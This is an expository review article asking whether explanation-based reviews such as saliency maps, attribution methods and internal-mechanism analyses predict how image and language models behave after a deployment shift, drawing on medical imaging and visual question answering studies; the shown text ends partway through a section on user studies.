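# Does passing an explanation-based review predict a model's behavior after a deployment shift?

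## What an explanation-based review is and what counts as a deployment shift

In an explanation-based review, people examine explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions before its release to judge whether it relies on the right features. The explanation is often a heatmap over an image or a set of highlighted words, marking the parts of the input that most influenced the output. It can also be an analysis of the model's internal parts. Reviewers approve the model if the features they find roughly match those a competent person would use.

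A deployment shift is a difference between the data that developers and reviewers worked with and the data that the model receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when users phrase their questions in ways that the developers' data didn't include. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a changed source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

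Reviewers look at explanations mainly to check for shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound basis for the prediction and may stop working elsewhere. For example, patients with pacemakers tend to have heart disease, so a model that detects pacemakers on chest X-rays will appear to detect heart disease well but will miss undiagnosed patients. Accuracy on ID data cannot expose this problem because the shortcut works there, but an explanation might.

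### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1. It reaches an AUC of 0.90 on X-rays that come from the same hospital as the training data but were held back from training. This means that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

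The reviewers take 100 of the held-back X-rays. For each one, software computes an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), which scores every pixel by how much it influenced the prediction. A radiologist who has not seen the maps outlines the heart on the same images. That outline is a human rationale, the region a person marks as the evidence for the correct answer.

The map has a value at every pixel, while the outline only marks a region, so comparing them takes one more step. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) kept only the map's highest-scoring pixels, matching the number of pixels in the marked region. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

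Suppose a radiologist marks a block of 20 cells in an image of 10 by 10 cells. Of the 20 hottest cells in the map, 15 fall inside the block and 5 fall near the shoulder. The intersection is 15 cells, the union is 20 + 20 − 15 = 25, and the IoU is 15/25 = 0.6. If the 20 hot cells had landed at random, about 4 would have hit the block, for an IoU of 4/36, or 0.11. If the marked region covered half the image, the same number of cells chosen at random as were marked would score about 0.33. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the marked region.

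Finally, the reviewers average the 100 scores and check the lowest-scoring maps for heat on implanted devices, text labels or image borders. They approve the model if the average meets their threshold and they find nothing alarming in the maps.

Explanation-based reviews have no agreed passing score. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023) reports a mean IoU of 0.82 on 20 images marked by chest radiologists. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (December 2025) reports a mean IoU of 0.08 and still concludes that its heatmaps confirm the use of clinically relevant features. Other reviews use different measures. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) uses a hit rate, the share of cases in which the single hottest point falls inside the expert's region. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), Wu,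 Shi and colleagues had clinicians rate 100 chest X-ray heatmaps, all from correctly classified images. The mean plausibility rating was 4.39 out of 5, and 9% of the maps showed heat that the clinicians attributed to image artifacts. Wu and colleagues drew a modest conclusion and asked for tests at other hospitals before any clinical use.

Others draw stronger conclusions. In *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification*, Alharbi (2026) trained a lung CT classifier that reached 98% accuracy on 165 test images from the same dataset as the training images. Alharbi inferred from the heatmaps of 15 test cases that the accuracy came from "medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations" and that the analysis supported regulatory approval.

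*Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* (Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates three measurements of the heart's main pumping chamber and uses them to flag two conditions, a severely thickened wall and an enlarged chamber. The team made maps for all 3,667 test X-rays from Columbia University's medical center. These highlighted the heart's outline and, to a lesser degree, some pacemakers, and the team concluded that the signal from the heart itself was the most important. Retraining without pacemaker and transplant patients made no significant difference. When the team ran the model on 8,003 X-rays from Stanford, the AUC fell slightly for the enlarged chamber, from 0.80 to 0.78, and much further for the thickened wall, from 0.79 to 0.67.

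The heatmaps for the three measurements looked very similar on each X-ray, so a reviewer at Columbia could hardly have used them to tell which of the two diagnoses the model would predict less well elsewhere. The drop in performance does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Bhave and colleagues list differences in X-ray equipment, in patients and in how readers interpret echocardiograms (the ultrasound scans that supplied the labels) among the possible causes, and a heatmap centered on the heart is compatible with all of them.

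### How software computes an attribution map

The oldest of the common methods uses the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel. For a greyscale image $I_0$ and the score $S_c$ of class $c$, the map is

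$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|_{I = I_0}$$

A high value means that a small change to this pixel would change the score a lot, not necessarily that the pixel produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, even though raising $x$ from 0 brought the output from 0 to 1.

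Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a neutral baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions over all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the software evaluates the gradient at about 20 to 300 points along the path. The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, so a black baseline gives zero attribution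 to the black parts of an X-ray, however the model uses them.

Occlusion tests how a classifier's output changes when part of the image is covered, and it needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Viviano and colleagues divide the image into a 15 by 15 grid, set one cell at a time to zero and record the size of the change. The method is easy to understand and comes close to a real experiment on the model. But an X-ray with a black square in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone.

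Most of the medical heatmaps above come from the method in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. The software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map. It takes the weighted sum of the maps, sets negative values to zero so that only evidence for the class remains, and stretches the result over the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a hot cell can show that something near the left edge of the heart mattered, but not what that something was.

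The choice of layer also affects what a reviewer sees. Bhave and colleagues used a method related to Grad-CAM that works at several depths of the network. The map from the deepest layer highlighted a broad area over the center of the chest, while sensitivity to pacemakers showed up mainly in shallower layers. A reviewer with only the deepest map would probably have missed the sensitivity to pacemakers.

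### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a person would point to. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used. IoU, hit rates and clinicians' ratings all measure plausibility.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a classifier's score might be the sum of two terms. The first depends on a metal marker that technicians at one clinic leave in the corner of the image and, like the function above, rises to 1 and then stays flat. The second is 0.1 times the size of the heart. An image with a marker value of 2 and a heart size of 1 scores 1.1, of which the marker contributes 1.0. But the slope is zero for the marker and 0.1 for the heart, so an input-gradient map highlights only the heart, and a radiologist would pass the model. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would attribute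 1.0 to the marker and 0.1 to the heart, and the radiologist would fail the model.

In the opposite case, a map is faithful but looks wrong because the model is wrong. Viviano and colleagues built a set of artificial images in which the task is to tell one cross from two. Every training image also contains a small box, and the corner it sits in gives away the answer. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box. When the researchers swapped the corners, the network's AUC fell to about 0, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of images backwards. Its integrated-gradients map highlighted the box. A reviewer would find that map implausible, but the swap shows that it correctly identified what the network was using.

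The swap was needed to settle the matter because faithfulness is a claim about cause and effect inside the model, and testing it requires changing the input or the model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Some medical authors now include this caveat in their methods. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs*, from June 2026, treats its Grad-CAM maps as an exploratory plausibility check and warns that inspecting them "cannot prove causal feature use" or fully exclude shortcuts.

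### Four kinds of shift

Data can change in very different ways after deployment, and a review might be informative about some of these changes and useless for others. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes each image by its attributes, such as its label, its color or the hospital it came from. In this framework, a shift changes how often the attributes occur and which ones occur together, but not how a given combination of attributes produces an image.

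The harshest case is a reversed correlation. Viviano and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the training data, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and in the test data they reversed these proportions. They kept the sites and the classes balanced, so a rule that ignores the heart and calls every PadChest image sick is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Wiles and colleagues use a milder shift that removes the correlation instead of reversing it, and the same rule would fall to 50% there. Correlations rarely reverse in real deployments, but researchers reverse them to make a model's reliance on the shortcut obvious.

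The usual shift in medicine is a new site or dataset, such as the move from Columbia to Stanford. Wiles and colleagues call this unseen data shift, because the attribute "hospital" takes a value that never occurred in training. Moving to a real new site changes several things at once. Bhave and colleagues trained a second model that could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, and the share of X-rays with an enlarged chamber also differed, at 17.1% in the Stanford data and 6.0% in the Columbia training set.

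For systems that answer questions about pictures, the relevant shift is often a change in the mix of questions. Suppose that most training questions about the color of a banana have the answer "yellow". A system can then do well without using the picture. If most bananas in the test are green or brown, the images and words are familiar and only the proportions have changed. In Wiles and colleagues' scheme, the closest match is low-data drift, where cases that were rare in training become common.

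Rewording the input is an even smaller shift, since the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. For example, one customer writes "cancel my order" and another writes "I don't want this any more". Wiles and colleagues ran their experiments on images and have no equivalent of this shift.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say explanations help with deployment shifts may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

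The ranking claim is that, among many models, those with better explanations do better after a shift. Testing it requires an explanation score and an accuracy on shifted data for each model. Viviano and colleagues made this comparison and found only a weak link between the two on real X-rays.

The training claim is that changing a model's explanations changes its behavior after a shift. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the training objective that grows when the input gradient is large in places an annotator has marked as irrelevant. They report that the resulting models generalize much better when conditions differ between training and test. This kind of training is called explanation supervision. Success would show that the intervention works, though the penalty might help for reasons that have little to do with which parts of the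 input the heatmap highlights. It would also leave open whether a good heatmap predicts behavior after a shift in a model trained without the penalty.

An approval decision needs the warrant claim, that a pass for one model justifies trust in that model. Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024), in *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, reason this way about a system already running in four hospitals. They used maps because an earlier study of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers had argued that external test data alone could not establish robustness. They judged it "unlikely" that the models had overfitted to particular institutions or scanners, because the maps highlighted the hazy patches typical of the disease. They acknowledge that they assessed the maps only by eye.

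The ranking claim can be true while the warrant claim is nearly worthless. Say that 50 of 100 candidate models would hold up after a shift and 50 would not, and that 45 of the robust models and 30 of the fragile ones pass the review. Robust models clearly pass more often. But of the 75 models that pass, only 45 are robust, so a pass has raised the odds from 50% to 60%. (The numbers are invented. Hardly anyone has measured the real ones.)

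The ranking claim also has a rival explanation. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which the models with higher accuracy on one dataset also did better on another. If better-trained models also have tidier maps, then map scores and OOD accuracy will rise together even when the maps add no information. For example, four hypothetical models might have IoU scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The lower two have an ID accuracy of 80% and an OOD accuracy of 60%, and the upper two have 90% and 70%. IoU and OOD accuracy correlate at 0.89 across all four, but between two models with the same ID accuracy, a higher IoU doesn't come with higher OOD accuracy. Every developer already has the ID accuracy, so the fair test is whether explanation scores improve on a forecast based on ID accuracy alone.

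### Before the shift or after it

A review takes place before deployment, so reviewers can make their maps only from ID data. An experiment that tests the review as a forecast must therefore score the explanations on ID data and then measure accuracy on shifted data. Many experiments score the explanations on the shifted data instead. Viviano and colleagues, for example, computed IoU on test images in which they had reversed the correlation. That design can show whether maps help diagnose a failure after it happens, but reviewers would not have those maps when deciding whether to approve a model.

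The two kinds of measurement can disagree. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, from 2023, studied networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. On the researchers' own dataset, most maps for the glaucoma class highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, consistent with medical criteria. On photographs from other sources, accuracy dropped, and the maps no longer matched the criteria even where the drop was slight. Maps made after the shift would have revealed the problem, but the maps available beforehand looked fine, even though they came from the same networks.

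## Four positions on what a passed review shows

The glaucoma networks had reassuring maps before the shift and poor ones after it. How much this counts against explanation-based reviews depends on how one interprets the earlier maps. Researchers take four main positions on this, though few hold any of them in pure form, and two of the teams below started with one position and ended up close to another.

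### A model that is right for the right reasons will keep working

The argument for this view is that many rules can fit the same training data equally well. Ross and colleagues cite a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of returning to hospital. It learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because patients with asthma had received better care, but pneumonia is more dangerous for them. The asthma rule would also have fit held-back records from the same source, so only someone who knows medicine and can see the rule would object to it.

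Ross and colleagues describe a procedure for producing models that fit the data about equally well for different reasons. They train a model, note which input features it is most sensitive to, and train a second model while penalizing sensitivity to those features. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert then picks the model with the best reasons. In this kind of explanation-based review, the reviewer chooses among candidates instead of approving or rejecting a single model.

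Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge". Such a model keeps working by definition, so the open question is whether a reviewer can recognize one. An explanation can show at most that the rules agree with experts' knowledge, and the reviewer has to infer from this that they generalize. Ross and colleagues also make it a condition that explanations faithfully describe the model's behavior. If they don't, a model can satisfy the reviewer and still use a shortcut, as the classifier with the metal marker did.

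Researchers in visual question answering (VQA), where a system can guess "yellow" for a banana without using the picture, reason in the same way. They test systems on VQA-CP, a dataset whose training and test questions have very different mixes of answers. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) describes a catastrophic drop in performance on this dataset for most leading systems of the time. *Taking a HINT* (2019) traces such failures to poor visual grounding, meaning that answers don't depend on the relevant part of the picture. Both papers try to fix this by training systems to rely on the regions that people consider important.

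In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) give the motive that matters most for deployment. They value correct reasoning because it suggests that a model will also work on data nobody can test, because there are too many cases or collecting them costs too much. They measure it with scores called right-reason metrics. One is the model's accuracy when it sees only the regions a person marked as relevant. Another is how often its answer stays the same when irrelevant regions change, and a third is how unsure it becomes when only irrelevant regions remain.

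In medical imaging, Viviano and colleagues cite earlier studies that assumed saliency maps could show that a model had not overfitted, and say they began with the same assumption. They therefore expected that training a network to ignore everything outside the region the expert marked would improve both its saliency maps and its accuracy after a shift. People who hold this view also expect the ranking claim to hold when the explanations come from in-distribution data.

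### A review can expose a fault but cannot clear a model

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and has not been told that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays. They conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the reviewer already suspects, but cannot be trusted to reveal one that the reviewer has not thought of.

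Part of the reason is that a heatmap describes one image and one class. To see the tag highlighted, the engineer needs an image that contains the tag and a map for the class it predicts. If the sample has no tagged images, the maps may look much like those of a sound model. Other shortcuts have no outline for a heatmap to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and they use a blurred background in their own tests.

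The asymmetry between passing and failing is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{robust} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{fragile} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{robust})}{P(\text{fragile})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{robust})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fragile})}$$

Failing a review can be strong evidence that a model is fragile even when passing is almost no evidence that it is robust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review fails 30% of fragile models and 2% of robust ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is robust by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, while a fail multiplies the odds that it is fragile by 0.30/0.02, or 15.

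This depends on false alarms being rare, and Adebayo and colleagues report that heatmaps can point to a shortcut in models that don't use it. If the review wrongly flagged 20% of robust models, a fail would multiply the odds that a model isn't robust by only 1.5, and a pass would multiply the odds that it is robust by only 1.14. A reviewer who sees a hospital tag highlighted therefore still has to check whether the model uses it, for instance by erasing the tag and running the model again.

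Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a more general objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They criticize explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. The model still makes the decision, and the explanation rationalizes it. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes their term for what the user gains, "ersatz understanding", and their worry that people come away with a false impression of understanding the model better. If they are right, a pass could be worse than no review, because it raises confidence without adding knowledge.

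Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team compared heatmaps with radiologists' judgments on chest X-rays, said that saliency maps "are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", The Decoder reported. Some clinics already use such maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst.

People who hold this view expect that reviewers will find a shortcut when told what to look for and will usually miss it otherwise. Others are less pessimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal a shortcut even when the reviewer does not already know about it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit the medical criticisms and defend a continuing role for explanations.

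### Only tests on shifted data show how a model handles shifted data

A doctor can prescribe a drug with a good trial record without knowing how it works. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* calls the same attitude toward medical AI reliabilism and presents it as a rival to explainable AI. Reliabilists ask whether a model is dependably correct, and they can accept a good record as grounds for trust even if nobody can explain the individual predictions. Grote contrasts this with another alternative, interpretability by design, which means building models simple enough to read directly.

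The strongest argument for testing is that a test on shifted data captures the effect of every cause of failure at once, while a heatmap helps only if the cause is visible in it. When Bhave and colleagues tested their heart model at Stanford, the fall in AUC reflected everything that differed between the two hospitals, and nobody had to guess the cause in advance.

Ying and colleagues reached this position after finding that their right-reason metrics predicted OOD accuracy no better than ID accuracy did. They concluded that nothing yet replaces testing on OOD data, though they still regard the metrics as sensible goals for a model. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, argues that in medicine, predictive performance, plausibility and faithfulness are different properties, and that showing one of them is a reason to test for the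 others, not a substitute for testing them. It calls for external and prospective validation, meaning tests at other sites and on patients who arrive after the model is finished.

The usual reply is that nobody can test every future shift. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that some systems, such as those for postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation because their errors have no serious consequences or because long use has validated them. But they hold that for complex tasks, no one can list all the scenarios in which a system might fail. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as the error in a missile's estimated position.

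The list of combinations to test grows quickly. If a chest X-ray model might be used on images from 20 types of scanner, 5 age groups, 2 sexes, 3 body positions and 10 kinds of implanted device, there are 6,000 combinations. Testing each on 200 labeled images would take 1.2 million images, and those tests still wouldn't cover a scanner that comes to market next year.

A good result at one new site also does not show what will happen at the next. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* points out that a model could keep its accuracy in a new setting while relying on different features. It recommends checking the explanations at the new site along with the accuracy, which would give a reviewer some warning if the model had found a new shortcut that happened to work there.

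These replies show that testing is incomplete, but not that explanations fill the gap. A reviewer's heatmaps also come from existing images, so they cannot cover a scanner that has not been built yet. Defenders of explanations have to show that what reviewers learn from heatmaps of familiar images carries over to unfamiliar ones. People who rely on testing expect that it will not, at least once the forecast accounts for ID accuracy.

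### Heatmaps are too weak, but a model's internals can forecast its behavior

Two models can give identical answers on every available test and still compute them differently. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give this as the reason to examine a model's internal workings. They have little faith in heatmaps. Following an earlier critique, they say heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions without yielding a claim that a test could refute. They want interpretations to be falsifiable, so that an intervention on the model could prove them wrong; reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism; and predictive, so that people can know in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

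Their main example is a translation system that renders "the doctor" in Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". In the hypothetical training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. An analyst finds a neuron that fires whenever the system picks the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the system infers gender from a profession, or it might represent "male", in which case there is no such bias. Analysis on the training data cannot distinguish these readings, because the two concepts always occur together there. Only new inputs can, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. Looking inside the model therefore gives the analyst two definite hypotheses to test, but it does not remove the ambiguity that Ross and colleagues started from.

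Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Probes are small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break this activity down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Concept bottleneck models must first predict concepts chosen by experts. Attention patterns record how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word, and Lee and colleagues rate them as failing all three standards.

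People who expect a model's internals to predict its behavior disagree about whether an analysis must identify causes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues that causes matter. The paper assumes that a consistently correct model must be carrying out some systematic solution. To decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, for example, the model has to compare the price with each bound. Changing the currency sign from dollars to lira should not affect the answer if the model still makes both comparisons. To find where the model stores the result of a comparison, researchers copy a piece of its internal activity from one input into the processing of another. If the answer changes as the proposed solution requires, that piece plays the causal role of the comparison.

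They object to purely statistical probes because reviewers who use one may be relying on a shortcut. The probe can learn any internal signal that accompanies correct answers in the available data, and that link may break when the data change.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ask only that an interpretation predict behavior. They call their stance instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories exist to predict observations and need not describe hidden reality. They note that geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without knowing the mechanism. In small models they trained for the study, attention patterns on ID data predicted which rule a model would follow on OOD data. But when they disabled the patterns, they found that some had been working against that rule. The effect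 of disabling them also differed between ID and OOD data, so a causal finding made before a shift may not hold after it.

The two approaches also differ in timing. Huang and colleagues identify the mechanism on ID data, then look for it again as the model processes each new input. Their method could be used to monitor a deployed model, but reviewers could not apply it before release to inputs they do not have. Li and colleagues use only ID data, as a reviewer would, but their forecast comes from a correlation across hundreds of models trained on the same task. A reviewer with one large model has no such population to learn from. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their work as a proof of concept.

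*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises doubts that apply to both approaches. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same system equally well. Probes can overfit, like any other trained classifier. Even when a probe can detect a concept in a network's activity, the network may not use that concept. To show that internals predict behavior, researchers must test the predictions on models and data they did not use to choose the analysis.

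### Where the positions part

The most basic disagreement is about whether explanations reveal shortcuts. Ross and colleagues conclude that they do, based on cases in which they had planted the shortcut themselves and so knew where to look. Adebayo and colleagues think that success in such cases depends mostly on this knowledge. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to keep reviewers from knowing what the shortcut is, and it should include sound models to measure false alarms.

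A review may identify everything the model looks at and still miss how the model uses it. Suppose that a classifier measures the width of the heart in pixels and calls anything over 130 enlarged. A new hospital's images show everything 20% larger, so a normal heart that would have measured 120 pixels measures 144, and the classifier flags it. The heatmap highlights the heart both before and after the change. Ross and colleagues could answer that their definition concerns the model's rule and that this rule was never sound. But the heatmap showed only where the model looked, and Viviano and colleagues came to suspect that the root cause of poor generalization may not always have a location in the image.

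The right-reasons view holds only if explanation scores track accuracy after a shift and improve on a forecast based on ID accuracy alone. People who trust only tests on shifted data expect no such improvement. Whether the scores track accuracy matters less to people who think a review can only expose faults, since a review could catch a few bad models without ranking the rest correctly.

Researchers separately dispute whether correcting a model's explanations makes it more robust. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, report that training toward random image regions helped about as much as training toward regions people had marked. They attribute the gains to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ying and colleagues later reported gains that disappeared when they used random regions.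 Both teams treat random regions as a control that such experiments need.

The remaining disagreement is whether a model's internals predict its behavior better than measures that take less work to obtain. Huang and colleagues compare their method with the model's own confidence and with probes that ignore causal roles. Li and colleagues check that attention patterns add information beyond a model's training settings. A reviewer choosing an analysis would also want the comparison to include heatmaps made from the same models before the same shift.

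## Can reviewers find a shortcut nobody told them about?

Explanations have exposed shortcuts in realistic medical models. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and then investigated what the networks had learned.

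### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

The earlier teams had collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset the same way, combining 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, most of them COVID-19 cases, with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single US hospital. Their second dataset came from one region of Spain and seemed less prone to this problem. It had 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from one hospital.

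DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset reached an AUC of 0.992 on held-back images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second. When the networks were trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease on it.

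The team then made attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The maps also highlighted arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The team then trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had changes in the lungs that a radiologist would expect, but also new or missing markers and different brightness at the borders.

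To check these findings, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive patient fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%.

The maps covered all four image collections, including those the networks had trained on, so a reviewer could have made such maps before any shift. But the researchers examined them after seeing the AUC fall, when they were already looking for a shortcut. They also had a good idea of what it might be, since they knew how the datasets had been assembled and cited an earlier study in which networks had detected pneumonia from text on X-rays.

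Their results are also a reason not to rely on external tests alone. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sites, and infected patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the image in both datasets. A network that uses such a feature can keep its accuracy at a new hospital, so part of the remaining 0.76 may come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanations before any clinical deployment. Their evidence supports using explanations to find faults, but it doesn't show that a network is sound if its maps reveal none.

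### Huskies, wolves and newsgroup posts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people could spot a shortcut nobody had mentioned. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's color or pose.

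The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that approximates a classifier around one input with a simpler model to show which parts of the input most affect its answer. After seeing the explanations, the number of students who trusted the classifier to work well in the real world fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

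Even with explanations, 11% of the students approved a faulty model. That error rate is low, but the task was easier than most reviews. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations, and both of the model's mistakes were clues to it. A reviewer working with in-distribution data will see few such mistakes. The experiment also had no sound classifier, so it cannot show how many good models the students would have rejected, and it had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

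A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to testing a forecast. They trained two classifiers to sort online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The first trained on the original posts, which contain giveaways such as header lines and authors' names. The second trained on posts with many of these giveaways removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-back posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects (57.3% to 69.0%). Someone choosing between them by accuracy on held-back posts would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

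Participants recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, compared the classifiers' explanations of up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers tested four ways of producing the explanations and choosing the posts, with 100 people for each. Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four. The explanations came from before the shift, and the better classifier was the one with higher accuracy after it. In this experiment, the explanations were a better predictor of accuracy after the shift than ID accuracy was.

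This result supports the ranking claim, but it rests on a single pair of classifiers. The side-by-side comparison also helped, because a word such as an author's name stands out when only one classifier relies on it. A reviewer with one model has no such contrast. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated reviews of many pairs of classifiers whose ID accuracies were nearly equal but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, and explanations again helped to pick the better one. However, the simulated reviewer distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, so the simulation assumed that reviewers recognize a shortcut when they see it.

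### What people do with a suspicious map

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues checked that assumption with several kinds of planted fault. To plant a shortcut, they trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. The other faults were wrong labels in the training data, a network with some of its learned weights reset, and pictures of dog breeds that the network had never learned.

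The maps did show the shortcut. The team compared maps from 15 attribution methods with a reference based on the map of the same background without the animal. The average similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Against a simpler reference with all the heat on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

People learned less from the maps than these scores would suggest. The team asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With input gradients and with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model with the shortcut. With integrated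 gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants who saw the shortcut model's maps said that the maps did not highlight the parts of the image they had expected, but some still recommended the model.

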